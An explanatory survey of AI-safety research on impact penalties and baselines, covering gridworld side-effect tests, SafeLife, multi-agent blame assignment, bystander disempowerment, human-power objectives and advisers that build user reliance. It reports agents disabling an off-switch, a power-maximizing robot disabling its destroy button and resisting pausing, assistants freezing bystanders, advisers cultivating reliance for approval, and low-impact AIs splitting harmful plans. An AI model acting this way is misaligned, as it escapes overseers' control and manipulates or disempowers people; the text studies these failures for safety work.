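The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests. Its reward gave it no reason to break a rescued vase or block a pallet, so the penalties themselves caused the failures on those tests. The table slightly understates how well relative reachability performed. In the 2018 experiments, it passed the vase test when γ was 1 and only losses counted, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

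### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

Researchers close the gap by simulating two futures after each action, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies to the action that dropped it. Turner and colleagues compared the futures nine steps into the episode. Krakovna and colleagues used a weighted sum over all later steps, which also includes slower effects.

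The off-switch test shows how much this matters. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two moves. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with the tests' discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch on the first move, it can get 250 points. If it does nothing on the first move, it can still get 249, because it could disable the switch on the second. Comparing the two moves therefore gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. If the simulation instead has the agent keep doing nothing, it shuts down, and the penalty is about 250.

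Even with simulated futures, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With simulated futures, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the expected outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent never opened the door, the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

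The group therefore recommended the inaction baseline, although they had preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018. For the vase on the belt, they suggested rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, so that it would lose reward by breaking the vase.

### Objections to doing nothing

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this remedy works in general. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore harm that follows from the work. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

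Lindner and colleagues propose separating means from results. Opening the door was a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo it, but keeping the vase unbroken was the purpose of the rescue. With a causal diagram, designers could forbid the agent from undoing any effects of reaching the goal. This works for tasks with a definite goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle other tasks.

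Naiff and Goel instead suggest a time limit on undoing changes. They would let an agent undo what it did a few steps ago, but reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people have since made decisions that depend on it. The benefit office of ten years ago is a good baseline for measuring lost control, but withdrawing all ten tools overnight would leave claimants waiting because the caseworkers who used to handle their claims have retired.

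A more basic objection is that doing nothing may be dangerous. If an agent driving on a motorway stops acting, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline is so much worse. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. The simulated futures have the same flaw, because an agent that jumps and then does nothing cannot prepare to land.

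Krakovna and colleagues had already answered this objection in 2020, saying that the baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. If the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it. This answer is fair when the aim is to identify which effects the agent caused, but it is little help to someone building the car. If the baseline is a crash, a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for any smaller accident, and under AUP even steering safely round a bend is a large departure from the baseline.

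Another option is to use a person instead of inaction as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent's performance with that of one that always delegates to a human. This is close to assuming, as in the benefit office, that a competent clerk would do the job if the tool did not. That assumption becomes less realistic as the clerks retire.

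Lindner and colleagues' last objection concerns systems in which small disturbances grow, such as the weather. Almost anything an agent does will eventually change which days it rains, and so will lead to a world very different from the one in which it did nothing. With a high λ, the agent does nothing. If the designers lower λ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer stop it from causing a hurricane. Better predictions make this problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the consequences. One solution, which goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities, so that an action counts as an impact only if it makes some kind of outcome more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that did this.

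### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had already built a test world with unstable dynamics. It runs on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many neighbours are alive, so disturbing one cell can disrupt a whole pattern. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for clearing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, and damage to them counts as a side effect. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

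Wainwright and Eckersley scored damage by comparing probabilities, roughly as Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested. They sampled 1,000 states after each episode and 1,000 from a run without the agent, then compared how often each cell was occupied. This took too much computation to use during training, so they trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

In levels without spawners, the penalty helped somewhat. On the clearing task with λ = 1, damage to the green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, and the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels with spawners, a penalty half as large raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents were destroying new cells to restore the board to its starting state, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. Sushi showed the same effect on a smaller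 board. On a task that only required finding the exit, even a small penalty cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, with a penalty based on comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. On a building task with spawners, the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. On a clearing task without spawners, however, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and the starting-state penalty did much better.

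So the starting-state baseline worked when the agent was the main source of change and failed when the world was changing by itself. The two penalties also measured change differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. The starting-state penalty counted every changed cell equally, while AUP penalized changes only slightly if the agent could easily reverse them.

### Language-model agents

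Most of this work predates AI agents built on language models, and little of it carried over directly to them. One reason, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), is that the measures require an agent to observe the state of its world, which is possible in a grid world but not on the internet. Some newer agent designs still use the stepwise baseline, including the one in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

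*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids the problem of observing states by keeping the form of the AUP penalty but replacing the Q values with scores from other models. Several weaker models rate each action that a stronger model proposes, and also rate a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two ratings. λ rises after a violation and falls after harmless actions, which steers the long-run rate of violations towards a target the user has set.

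In a text adventure game, a model without the penalty committed ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With the penalty and a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. The method also stayed close to its targets when language models wrote software.

The game had no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. Starting from a safe action answers the objection about the car, but somebody must already know which action is safe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this can be hard to specify. They also say that controlling a long-run rate is poor protection against very rare catastrophes.

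Other recent work drops the baseline and targets particular harms. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours that can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising such damage reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps, while the share of favours the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Both approaches suit harms that someone can name beforehand or that a single action causes, but a slow loss of control may not fit either description.

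### A hundred small steps

The starting-state baseline is a fixed-date baseline set at the moment the agent starts. The stepwise inaction baseline is a rolling baseline that also filters out whatever would have happened during that step anyway. The gridworld results favour the rolling baseline, but those episodes last only about 20 steps.

As in the percentage example, small losses can add up over a longer task. Suppose each step permanently removes 0.9% of an agent's remaining ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Every step stays within a 1% tolerance, but after 100 steps the agent has only 0.991^100, or about 40%, of its original ability.

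AUP has no explicit tolerance, but the task reward acts as one, because SCALE is always the agent's current ability. With λ = 1 and a reward of 0.01 per step, each step's reward exceeds its penalty of 0.009, so the agent continues. Over a hundred steps, the penalties total 0.9, which is still less than the total reward of 1. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would be penalized 0.009 for the first step at each of the hundred steps, or 0.9 in total (ignoring discounting). That step earns only 0.01, so the agent would never begin.

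The penalty under the inaction baseline continues to count past departures, so it captures the slow loss, but this also led the agent to put the vase back. The stepwise baseline stopped this offsetting by leaving past departures out. An assessor who only measures a system can use a baseline that counts past departures without causing any offsetting. But if a company's profits depend on the measurement, the company may prefer to block other people's changes or reverse its own useful ones.

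The inaction baseline is also limited when the assessed system is one of many, because it removes only that system and leaves the others running. This makes it a leave-one-out baseline, so in the threshold example, a penalty on lost human control would be zero at every step for each of the ten tools.

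## Experiments and models with several agents

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had already noticed that an AI that does little by itself can do a great deal together with others. Their paper, posted online in 2017, includes an example that uses this effect and a warning about it.

Their AI loses reward for its impact on the world, as the gridworld agents did, and the baseline is the world in which nobody turned it on. To give that world a real probability, they would send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI then estimates the probabilities of millions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, first assuming the signal arrives and then assuming it fails. In one version, the AI's impact is the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities.

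Even this baseline needs an assumption about what would happen without the AI. If the signal failed, the engineers would probably try again, and the baseline world would soon contain the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard later attempts.

### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use two AIs, Alice to work out the laser's x-coordinate and Bob to work out its y-coordinate.

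Alice's reward and penalty depend only on worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the y-coordinate, so the laser misses the asteroid whatever Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore earns her the reward and has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about worlds in which she is off. In reality both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

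The arrangement is meant to allow this one large impact and no others. If Alice tried to escape from her computer, she would have a large impact even with Bob off, so the penalty would apply. But a harm that needed a contribution from each AI would go unpenalized, just as the laser does.

It also matters that the two cannot see each other. If Alice were a robot and met Bob in the corridor, she would have to act as though he were off even though she could see him walking past. Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour would then become undefined.

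### Can indifference prevent a joint impact?

At the end of the paper, they warn that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact through their separate decisions. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and do not work out the details.

The laser example already counts against it, because Alice and Bob together move an asteroid even though they are indifferent to each other and each has a low impact by its own measure.

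Indifference replaces the leave-one-out baseline with the stand-alone baseline. An ordinary low-impact AI takes the other AIs as they are and measures its impact against the case where only it is missing. An indifferent AI measures its impact as if the others were off. The table applies both baselines to the laser, counting a deflected asteroid as an impact of 100, and to the earlier examples.

| | Joint effect | Effect each AI measures without indifference | Effect each AI measures with indifference |
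|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, two AIs | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold example, only six tools | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold example, ten tools | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Percentage example, 100 systems | 95.2 | 0.15 | 3 |

Indifference helps in the percentage example. If each AI avoids any action that reduces people's control by more than 1 point, all 100 systems go ahead without indifference and none does with it. In the laser and six-tool cases, indifference keeps each AI from noticing an effect it would otherwise have noticed. Requiring every AI to pass the test both with and without indifference would catch three of the four cases, but the office with ten tools would still lose all its control.

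The remedy makes more sense against collusion. An AI that gets no credit for what happens while other AIs are running has no reason to split a dangerous plan into harmless-looking parts and hand them out. But the tools in the benefit office have no such plan, and they read each other's output, so the fraud filter could hardly assume that the income estimator was not running.

### Dividing a joint penalty among robots

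Another approach is to measure the joint effect and then divide it among the agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves may block a narrow corridor that human workers need. A central monitor computes a penalty for the robots' combined behaviour, and their method, RECON, assigns each robot a share of it. Each robot then replans its work to reduce its share, though finishing the task still takes priority.

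To find a robot's share, RECON keeps everything else fixed and changes only the features that the robot controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. It looks for the lowest joint penalty the robot could have reached this way. If R is the current joint penalty, R_max the highest possible one and R_i the lowest that robot i could have reached, the robot's score is

b_i = ½ × (R_max + R − R_i),

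leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its blame is its share of all the scores, multiplied by the joint penalty:

B_i = R × b_i / Σ_j b_j.

Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, which brings the maximum penalty of 10, while one large shelf brings no penalty. Robots A and B carry large shelves and robot C carries a small one. Either A or B could have cleared the corridor by carrying a small shelf, so each scores ½ × (10 + 10) = 10. C could not have improved anything, so it scores ½ × 10 = 5. A and B each receive 4 of the blame, and C receives 2.

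If C carries a large shelf too, no robot can clear the corridor by changing its own load. A leave-one-out comparison would attribute no harm to any of them, but RECON gives all three a score of 5 and an equal share of the 10. In the threshold example, RECON would also give each of the ten tools 10 points, the same as the Shapley share.

However, in the original example, C received blame for carrying a small shelf. The formula gives every robot a score of at least half of R_max, whether or not it contributed. If the benefit office bought an eleventh tool that only printed letterheads, RECON would assign it the same blame as each of the other ten.

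Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, each with five layouts. Underwater robots could damage coral by carrying chemical samples past it in a group, kitchen robots had to keep food away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots could block corridors. The penalty levelled off as more robots joined, because an eleventh robot makes little difference when ten already block a corridor. When half of the robots changed their plans, RECON led to lower penalties than the alternatives, including a version of the "difference reward", which compares the joint result with what it would be if one agent were absent or acted differently.

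A further experiment ran the coral task indoors with two small wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects caused them in 40.3% of the states they encountered, compared with 38.9% for robots trained with the difference reward and 10.3% for robots using RECON. The RECON robots also used a learned model to predict penalties in unfamiliar situations, so some of the improvement may come from that model rather than from the way RECON divides blame.

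RECON depends on a monitor that already has a measure of how bad each combined state is. In a warehouse, the monitor can count shelves in corridors. For human control, it would need values of C(S), which the Shapley share also requires.

### Rules for sharing blame

RECON compares what a robot did with the best it could have done, not with a world without the robot. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies this idea to the whole group. It divides blame among the agents for the gap between what they achieved and the best they could have achieved together. By this standard, an agent can deserve blame even if everyone would be worse off without it, because it could have helped more.

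They compare five rules:

- Marginal contribution blames an agent for whatever the group would gain if that agent alone changed its behaviour in the best way.
- The Shapley value averages an agent's added effect over all orders, as before, but "arriving" now means switching to better behaviour.
- The Banzhaf index is similar but gives every set of other agents the same weight.
- Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as it can without giving any group more than that group could have put right by itself.
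- Average participation, their own rule, takes what each possible group could have put right, splits it equally among the members who ever make a difference, and averages over the groups.

One of their tests has four agents that choose between an upper and a lower path at every step. All four always choose the upper one. The group gains a point at each step if at least m agents are on the lower path and loses a point otherwise, so m agents would have to change together to improve the result. The rules' formulas give these totals for the blame handed out, as a percentage of the shortfall:

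| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 50 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 100 | 73 | 33 | 7 |

Marginal contribution has the same weakness as the leave-one-out baseline. It assigns the whole shortfall to each of the four agents when any one of them could fix the problem, but assigns none of it to any agent when two or more must act together. The benefit office is a case of m = 5, since it would have to withdraw five tools to regain control.

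The Shapley value looks best in this table, but it can penalize an agent for improving. Suppose an income estimator in the benefit office is badly set up, and a fraud filter can either rely on it or ignore it. If the filter ignores the estimator, the office scores 2 whether the estimator is good or bad. If the filter relies on it, the office scores 0 with the bad estimator and would score 10 with a good one.

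If the filter relies on the bad estimator, the shortfall is 10. Fixing the estimator alone would recover all 10 points, and changing the filter alone would recover 2, so the filter's Shapley blame is ½ × 2 + ½ × (10 − 10) = 1. If the filter ignores the estimator, the shortfall drops to 8. But then neither change helps without the other, so the two tools split the blame equally and the filter's share rises to 4. A regulator who set fines this way would fine the filter's vendor more for working around someone else's mistake. Under marginal contribution, by contrast, the filter's blame falls from 2 to 0.

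Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can at once divide the whole shortfall, treat equivalent agents equally, assign no blame to agents that never make a difference, and guarantee that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the result. Average participation drops the requirement to divide the whole shortfall and keeps a weaker form of the guarantee.

The paper also covers cases where nobody knows exactly how the agents behaved. An assessor can keep this uncertainty from ever increasing an agent's blame by using the lowest figure consistent with the evidence, but this leaves more of the shortfall unassigned. In the paper's experiments, the rules that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

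### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

These methods are meant to identify who caused a loss, but an assessor may also want to know who suffered it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues study how an AI assistant affects other people when it helps its user. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated boards that contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training does not refer to the bystander's interests.

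They measure the bystander's influence by how much its actions tell an observer about where it will be a few steps later. If each of four actions reliably led to a different square, the bystander would have 2 bits of influence. If all four led to the same square, it would have none. Bystander disempowerment is

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's influence added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant chose its actions at random.

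The group generated 100 layouts on a five-by-five board for each of four ability levels and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to infer and pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
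| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Others narrowed a passage and stayed in it, or froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to remove that noise. The other objective already assumes that the bystander moves randomly, so the assistant has less reason to freeze it.

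The rates of 27% to 96% are less alarming than they sound because they count any fall in influence, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, and only the 96% is far above that. The program that generated the layouts also searched for starting positions where boxes could trap the user, so the rates would probably differ on ordinary boards. The increase from 27% to 96% is a stronger result because only the assistant's objective changed.

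The choice of baseline could change these results too. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, but the trained one leaves it alone because moving it does nothing for the user. The trained assistant therefore disempowers the bystander compared with the random assistant, but does no harm compared with having no assistant, because the box would stay where it is.

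The error can also be in the opposite direction. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's influence in the reference case. The harm from a trained assistant that freezes people could therefore look larger when measured against an empty board than against a random assistant.

Nobody has run Disempower-Grid with many assistants, but the choice of baseline would matter there. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits of influence if at least one door to its room is open and none if every door is blocked. If the room has two doors and two assistants each block one, removing either assistant restores the 2 bits, so each has a leave-one-out loss of 2 and a stand-alone loss of 0. If the room has only one door and both assistants have put boxes in front of it, the bystander again has no influence, but each assistant has a leave-one-out loss of 0 and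 a stand-alone loss of 2.

The program's estimate of the bystander's influence is also based on everyone else moving at random for the next few steps. It therefore detects boxes that an assistant has already put in the way, but not an assistant's readiness to block whichever door the bystander tries. Similarly, if someone could veto a person's every choice, that person would still appear to have full influence until the veto was used.

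### Maximizing human power

One remedy is to train the assistant to value the bystander's influence as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting the two equally. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take this idea much further by making human power the AI's whole objective. They set this out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The AI measures each person's power by the range of goals they could reach, without trying to guess what they want. It then combines the power of all people, now and in the future, and favours actions that lead to a higher total.

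The later version combines people's power at one moment as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is person h's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, a hundred people with 1 bit each give P = −5.6. If 99 of them lose their bit and the other ends up with 100 bits, P falls to −6.6. The formula therefore registers the concentration of power that a simple total would miss.

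In a small test of the earlier version, the AI controlled a robot that shared a grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham say that tests in large environments with several agents and real people are still needed.

An AI with this objective doesn't need a baseline to choose its actions, because it compares the futures they would lead to, and subtracting the same baseline from each would leave their order unchanged. An auditor who wants to know how much control people have lost still needs one, and so does a designer who wants to set a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention using long-term human power as a limit on an AI with some other goal. The limit could require the AI to keep that power from decreasing over time (a rolling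 baseline) or to keep it above its starting level (a fixed-date baseline). After a loss from an outside cause, the lower level would become the new standard under the rolling limit, while the fixed limit might leave the AI with no permitted action.

The AI's absence also serves as a baseline when people want to switch it off. In one of their models, a person has more power with the robot running than without it. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it but leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to pause it too often or the person depends too much on the robot. With 100 bits of power when the robot is running and 90 when it is not, the robot allows pausing only if the chance of a press at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. With a gap of 50 bits, their approximation puts the limit near 1 in 50.

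This could make it harder for people to reverse a decision to use AI. As caseworkers retire, the office has less power without its AI, and an AI with this objective gains a reason to resist being paused. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan for a small chance of breaking down at every step, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. The calculation would then include a world without the AI again, and the designers would have to choose how much weight to give it.

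The designers must also choose which possible goals to count. A list with a thousand kinds of holiday and one entry for voting would give travel agents more weight than elections. The later paper acknowledges this kind of distortion and suggests deriving the goals from the possible states of the world, but the result then depends heavily on how finely the model divides those states.

The framework has one AI and many people, so any other AI systems would have to be part of the surrounding world. If each of the benefit office's ten tools had this objective and treated the other nine tools' behavior as fixed, it would calculate that switching itself off restored no human power. To restore any, it would need a way to get four others to stop at the same time.

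## An adviser that changes how much its user relies on it

The assistants in Disempower-Grid took away a bystander's influence by moving boxes or blocking doors. An AI system that only gives advice can't do that, and its user can always ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), Adam Oberman models how such an adviser can still reduce its user's control. Each piece of advice can change how likely the user is to follow the next.

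His example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and none of the directions did any harm.

### How reliance grows

Reliance, written ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0.3, the person does what the adviser recommends 30% of the time and what they would have done anyway the other 70%. From one round of advice to the next, it changes by the rule

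ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) × ε_t + η × (1 − ε_t).

The growth rate η measures how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and zero for a plain answer. It acts only on 1 − ε_t, the part of the person's behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. The decay rate δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If both rates stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), which is 50% when the two rates are equal.

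Oberman assumes that the adviser is rewarded for approval, and that users who already rely on it approve of it more. In one numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it immediately gets 0.1 fewer units of approval. With a new user, it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The message therefore increases the adviser's total reward only if all later rounds together have more than ten times the weight of the present one. If each round counts for 0.9 times the one before, the later rounds have nine times the weight, and the best policy is to answer plainly. If each counts for 0.99 times the one before, they have 99 times the weight, and the best policy is to build reliance until it reaches about 90%.

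The model is deliberately simple. Reliance depends on how the adviser cultivates it, not on whether the advice is good, although real people often stop following advice that turns out badly. The model also uses a single number for reliance on every subject, so it can't describe someone who trusts a chatbot about recipes but not about money. People in the model either follow the advice or ignore it, which leaves out a driver who is told to take an odd detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road.

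### The disempowerment index

To measure the loss, Oberman compares what the person could secure alone at the start with what they can secure now:

Dis_t = V_alone(x_0) − E[V_t].

V_alone(x_0) is the most the person could achieve without the adviser from the starting situation x_0, judged by what they wanted then. V_t is what they can achieve from their situation at time t, given their current reliance and the advice they actually get. E is the average over the ways the interaction could have gone.

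An invented example illustrates the index's three parts. Suppose that when an investor first consulted an adviser, she could have secured a retirement income of 100 by herself. On its advice, she put some of her savings into a fund she can't withdraw from, and acting alone she could now secure 80. She also follows half of its recommendations without checking them, so if the advice turned bad, she could be sure of only 45. The advice is actually decent, and she can expect 70.

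- The world already steered: 100 − 80 = 20.
- The guarantee lost: 80 − 45 = 35.
- The credit for help: 70 − 45 = 25.

Her index is 20 + 35 − 25 = 30, which is also 100 − 70.

The credit can hide a large loss of control. If an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the index is zero however much the person relies on it. But relying on the adviser still leaves the person less protected if the advice changes. Human control is an ability, so the guarantee is a better measure of it than the index. An assessor should report the guarantee and the index separately.

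### A hundred small changes

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always do the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. They can guarantee a value of 1 − ε per round, so their loss increases one for one with their reliance on the adviser.

Suppose reliance starts at zero, the growth rate is 0.01 in every round and there is no decay. The first round adds 1 percentage point of reliance, the second adds 0.99 and the hundredth adds 0.37. An assessor with a rolling baseline never finds an increase of more than 1 point, but after 100 rounds reliance has risen from zero to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A single check at launch does not bound the later loss, because reliance keeps changing as the user and the adviser interact.

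Looking at what each message recommends can miss even the 1 point. A message can recommend exactly what the person was about to do and still make them rely more on the adviser. It doesn't change what they do in that round, but it gives the next message more influence.

Oberman models only one adviser, so the following example with ten is invented. Suppose ten advisers each contribute 0.001 to the growth rate, and all add to the same total reliance. Together they have the same effect as the single adviser, and reliance reaches 63% after 100 rounds. Without one of them, the growth rate is 0.009 and reliance reaches 59.5%. Removing any one adviser therefore lowers reliance by about 4 percentage points, and the ten separate reductions add up to about 39 of the 63 points.

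The rest goes missing for the same reason as in the percentage example, because each adviser removes a share of whatever independence the person has left. The gap widens with time:

| Rounds | Reliance since the start | Added in the latest round | Leave-one-out loss, each adviser | Sum of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 3.9 | 38.9 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 17.3 |
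| 500 | 99.3 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 4.3 |

After ten rounds, the leave-one-out baseline accounts for nearly the whole loss. After 500, the person follows almost all the advice, and removing one adviser makes almost no difference. If an assessor waits until the harm is obvious, it will be much harder to trace to any single adviser.

These figures apply only if the advisers share one pool of reliance. If the person used one for recipes and another for tax returns, the losses would not overlap and would add up to the total loss. The figures also apply only if nothing replaces the missing adviser. Someone who gave up one chatbot might put the same questions to another, and then the leave-one-out loss would be close to zero from the beginning.

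### When unused skills fade

The index compares everything that happens later with the unassisted person at the start. Oberman admits this is a limitation, because people lose skills they don't use. The model omits this loss, so it understates what has happened to a driver who once knew the city and would now get lost in it.

An adviser's effect could be judged against how the person did before using it or how they would do now without it. "Without it" could mean that the adviser is taken away now or that the person never had it, and these give very different results. Suppose a driver could find 80 of 100 addresses unaided when she installed a navigation app. Five years later, she finds 95 with the app and 50 without it. If she had never installed it, five more years of practice would have brought her to 90.

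| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaided today (50) with unaided at the start (80) | Loss of 30 |
| Unaided today (50) with unaided today if she had never used the app (90) | Loss of 40 |
| Using the app today (95) with the app switched off today (50) | Gain of 45 |

The last comparison makes the app look better as the driver gets worse. When the app was new, it helped her find 15 more addresses. Now it helps her find 45 more, but she used to find 30 of those by herself. The same would happen in the benefit office, where every retirement makes the remaining tools look more valuable.

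To measure the app's effect on her skill, we should compare her with the driver she would be if she had never used it, because age, practice and new roads would have changed her anyway. Her earlier self is a reasonable substitute only if her skill would have stayed about the same without the app. Whether she still has enough control is a separate question, which depends on what she can do today with the app switched off and whether finding half the addresses is good enough.

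Nobody can observe how the same driver would have turned out without the app, but a randomly chosen control group can serve as a substitute. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments that used such groups. In one, with 585 people in the final analysis, everyone attempted three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more with or without a chatbot, and finally another three alone. Chatbot users solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group.

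In the same experiment, people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers did 11 percentage points worse than on their first test, while the control group did 1 point better. The loss is therefore almost the same whether the baseline is people's own starting level or the control group, as one would expect in a session of about 15 minutes. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the 11-point drop may partly reflect differences between those who used it for answers and those who didn't. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

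The choice of baseline matters more over months or years. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The baseline here is the doctors' own earlier performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt the result: the study included only nineteen doctors, their patients differed between the two periods, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

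A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding such a polyp were about the same before and after.

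But these less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. If they would have improved in that time without AI, staying level was a loss compared with never having used it. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although their analysis found no significant effect of time. The trial also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, while the earlier study tested doctors who were still using it for other patients, so a temporary loss could explain both results.

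### Real conversations with Claude

Oberman's growth rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real chatbot. The largest study of related behaviour is *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

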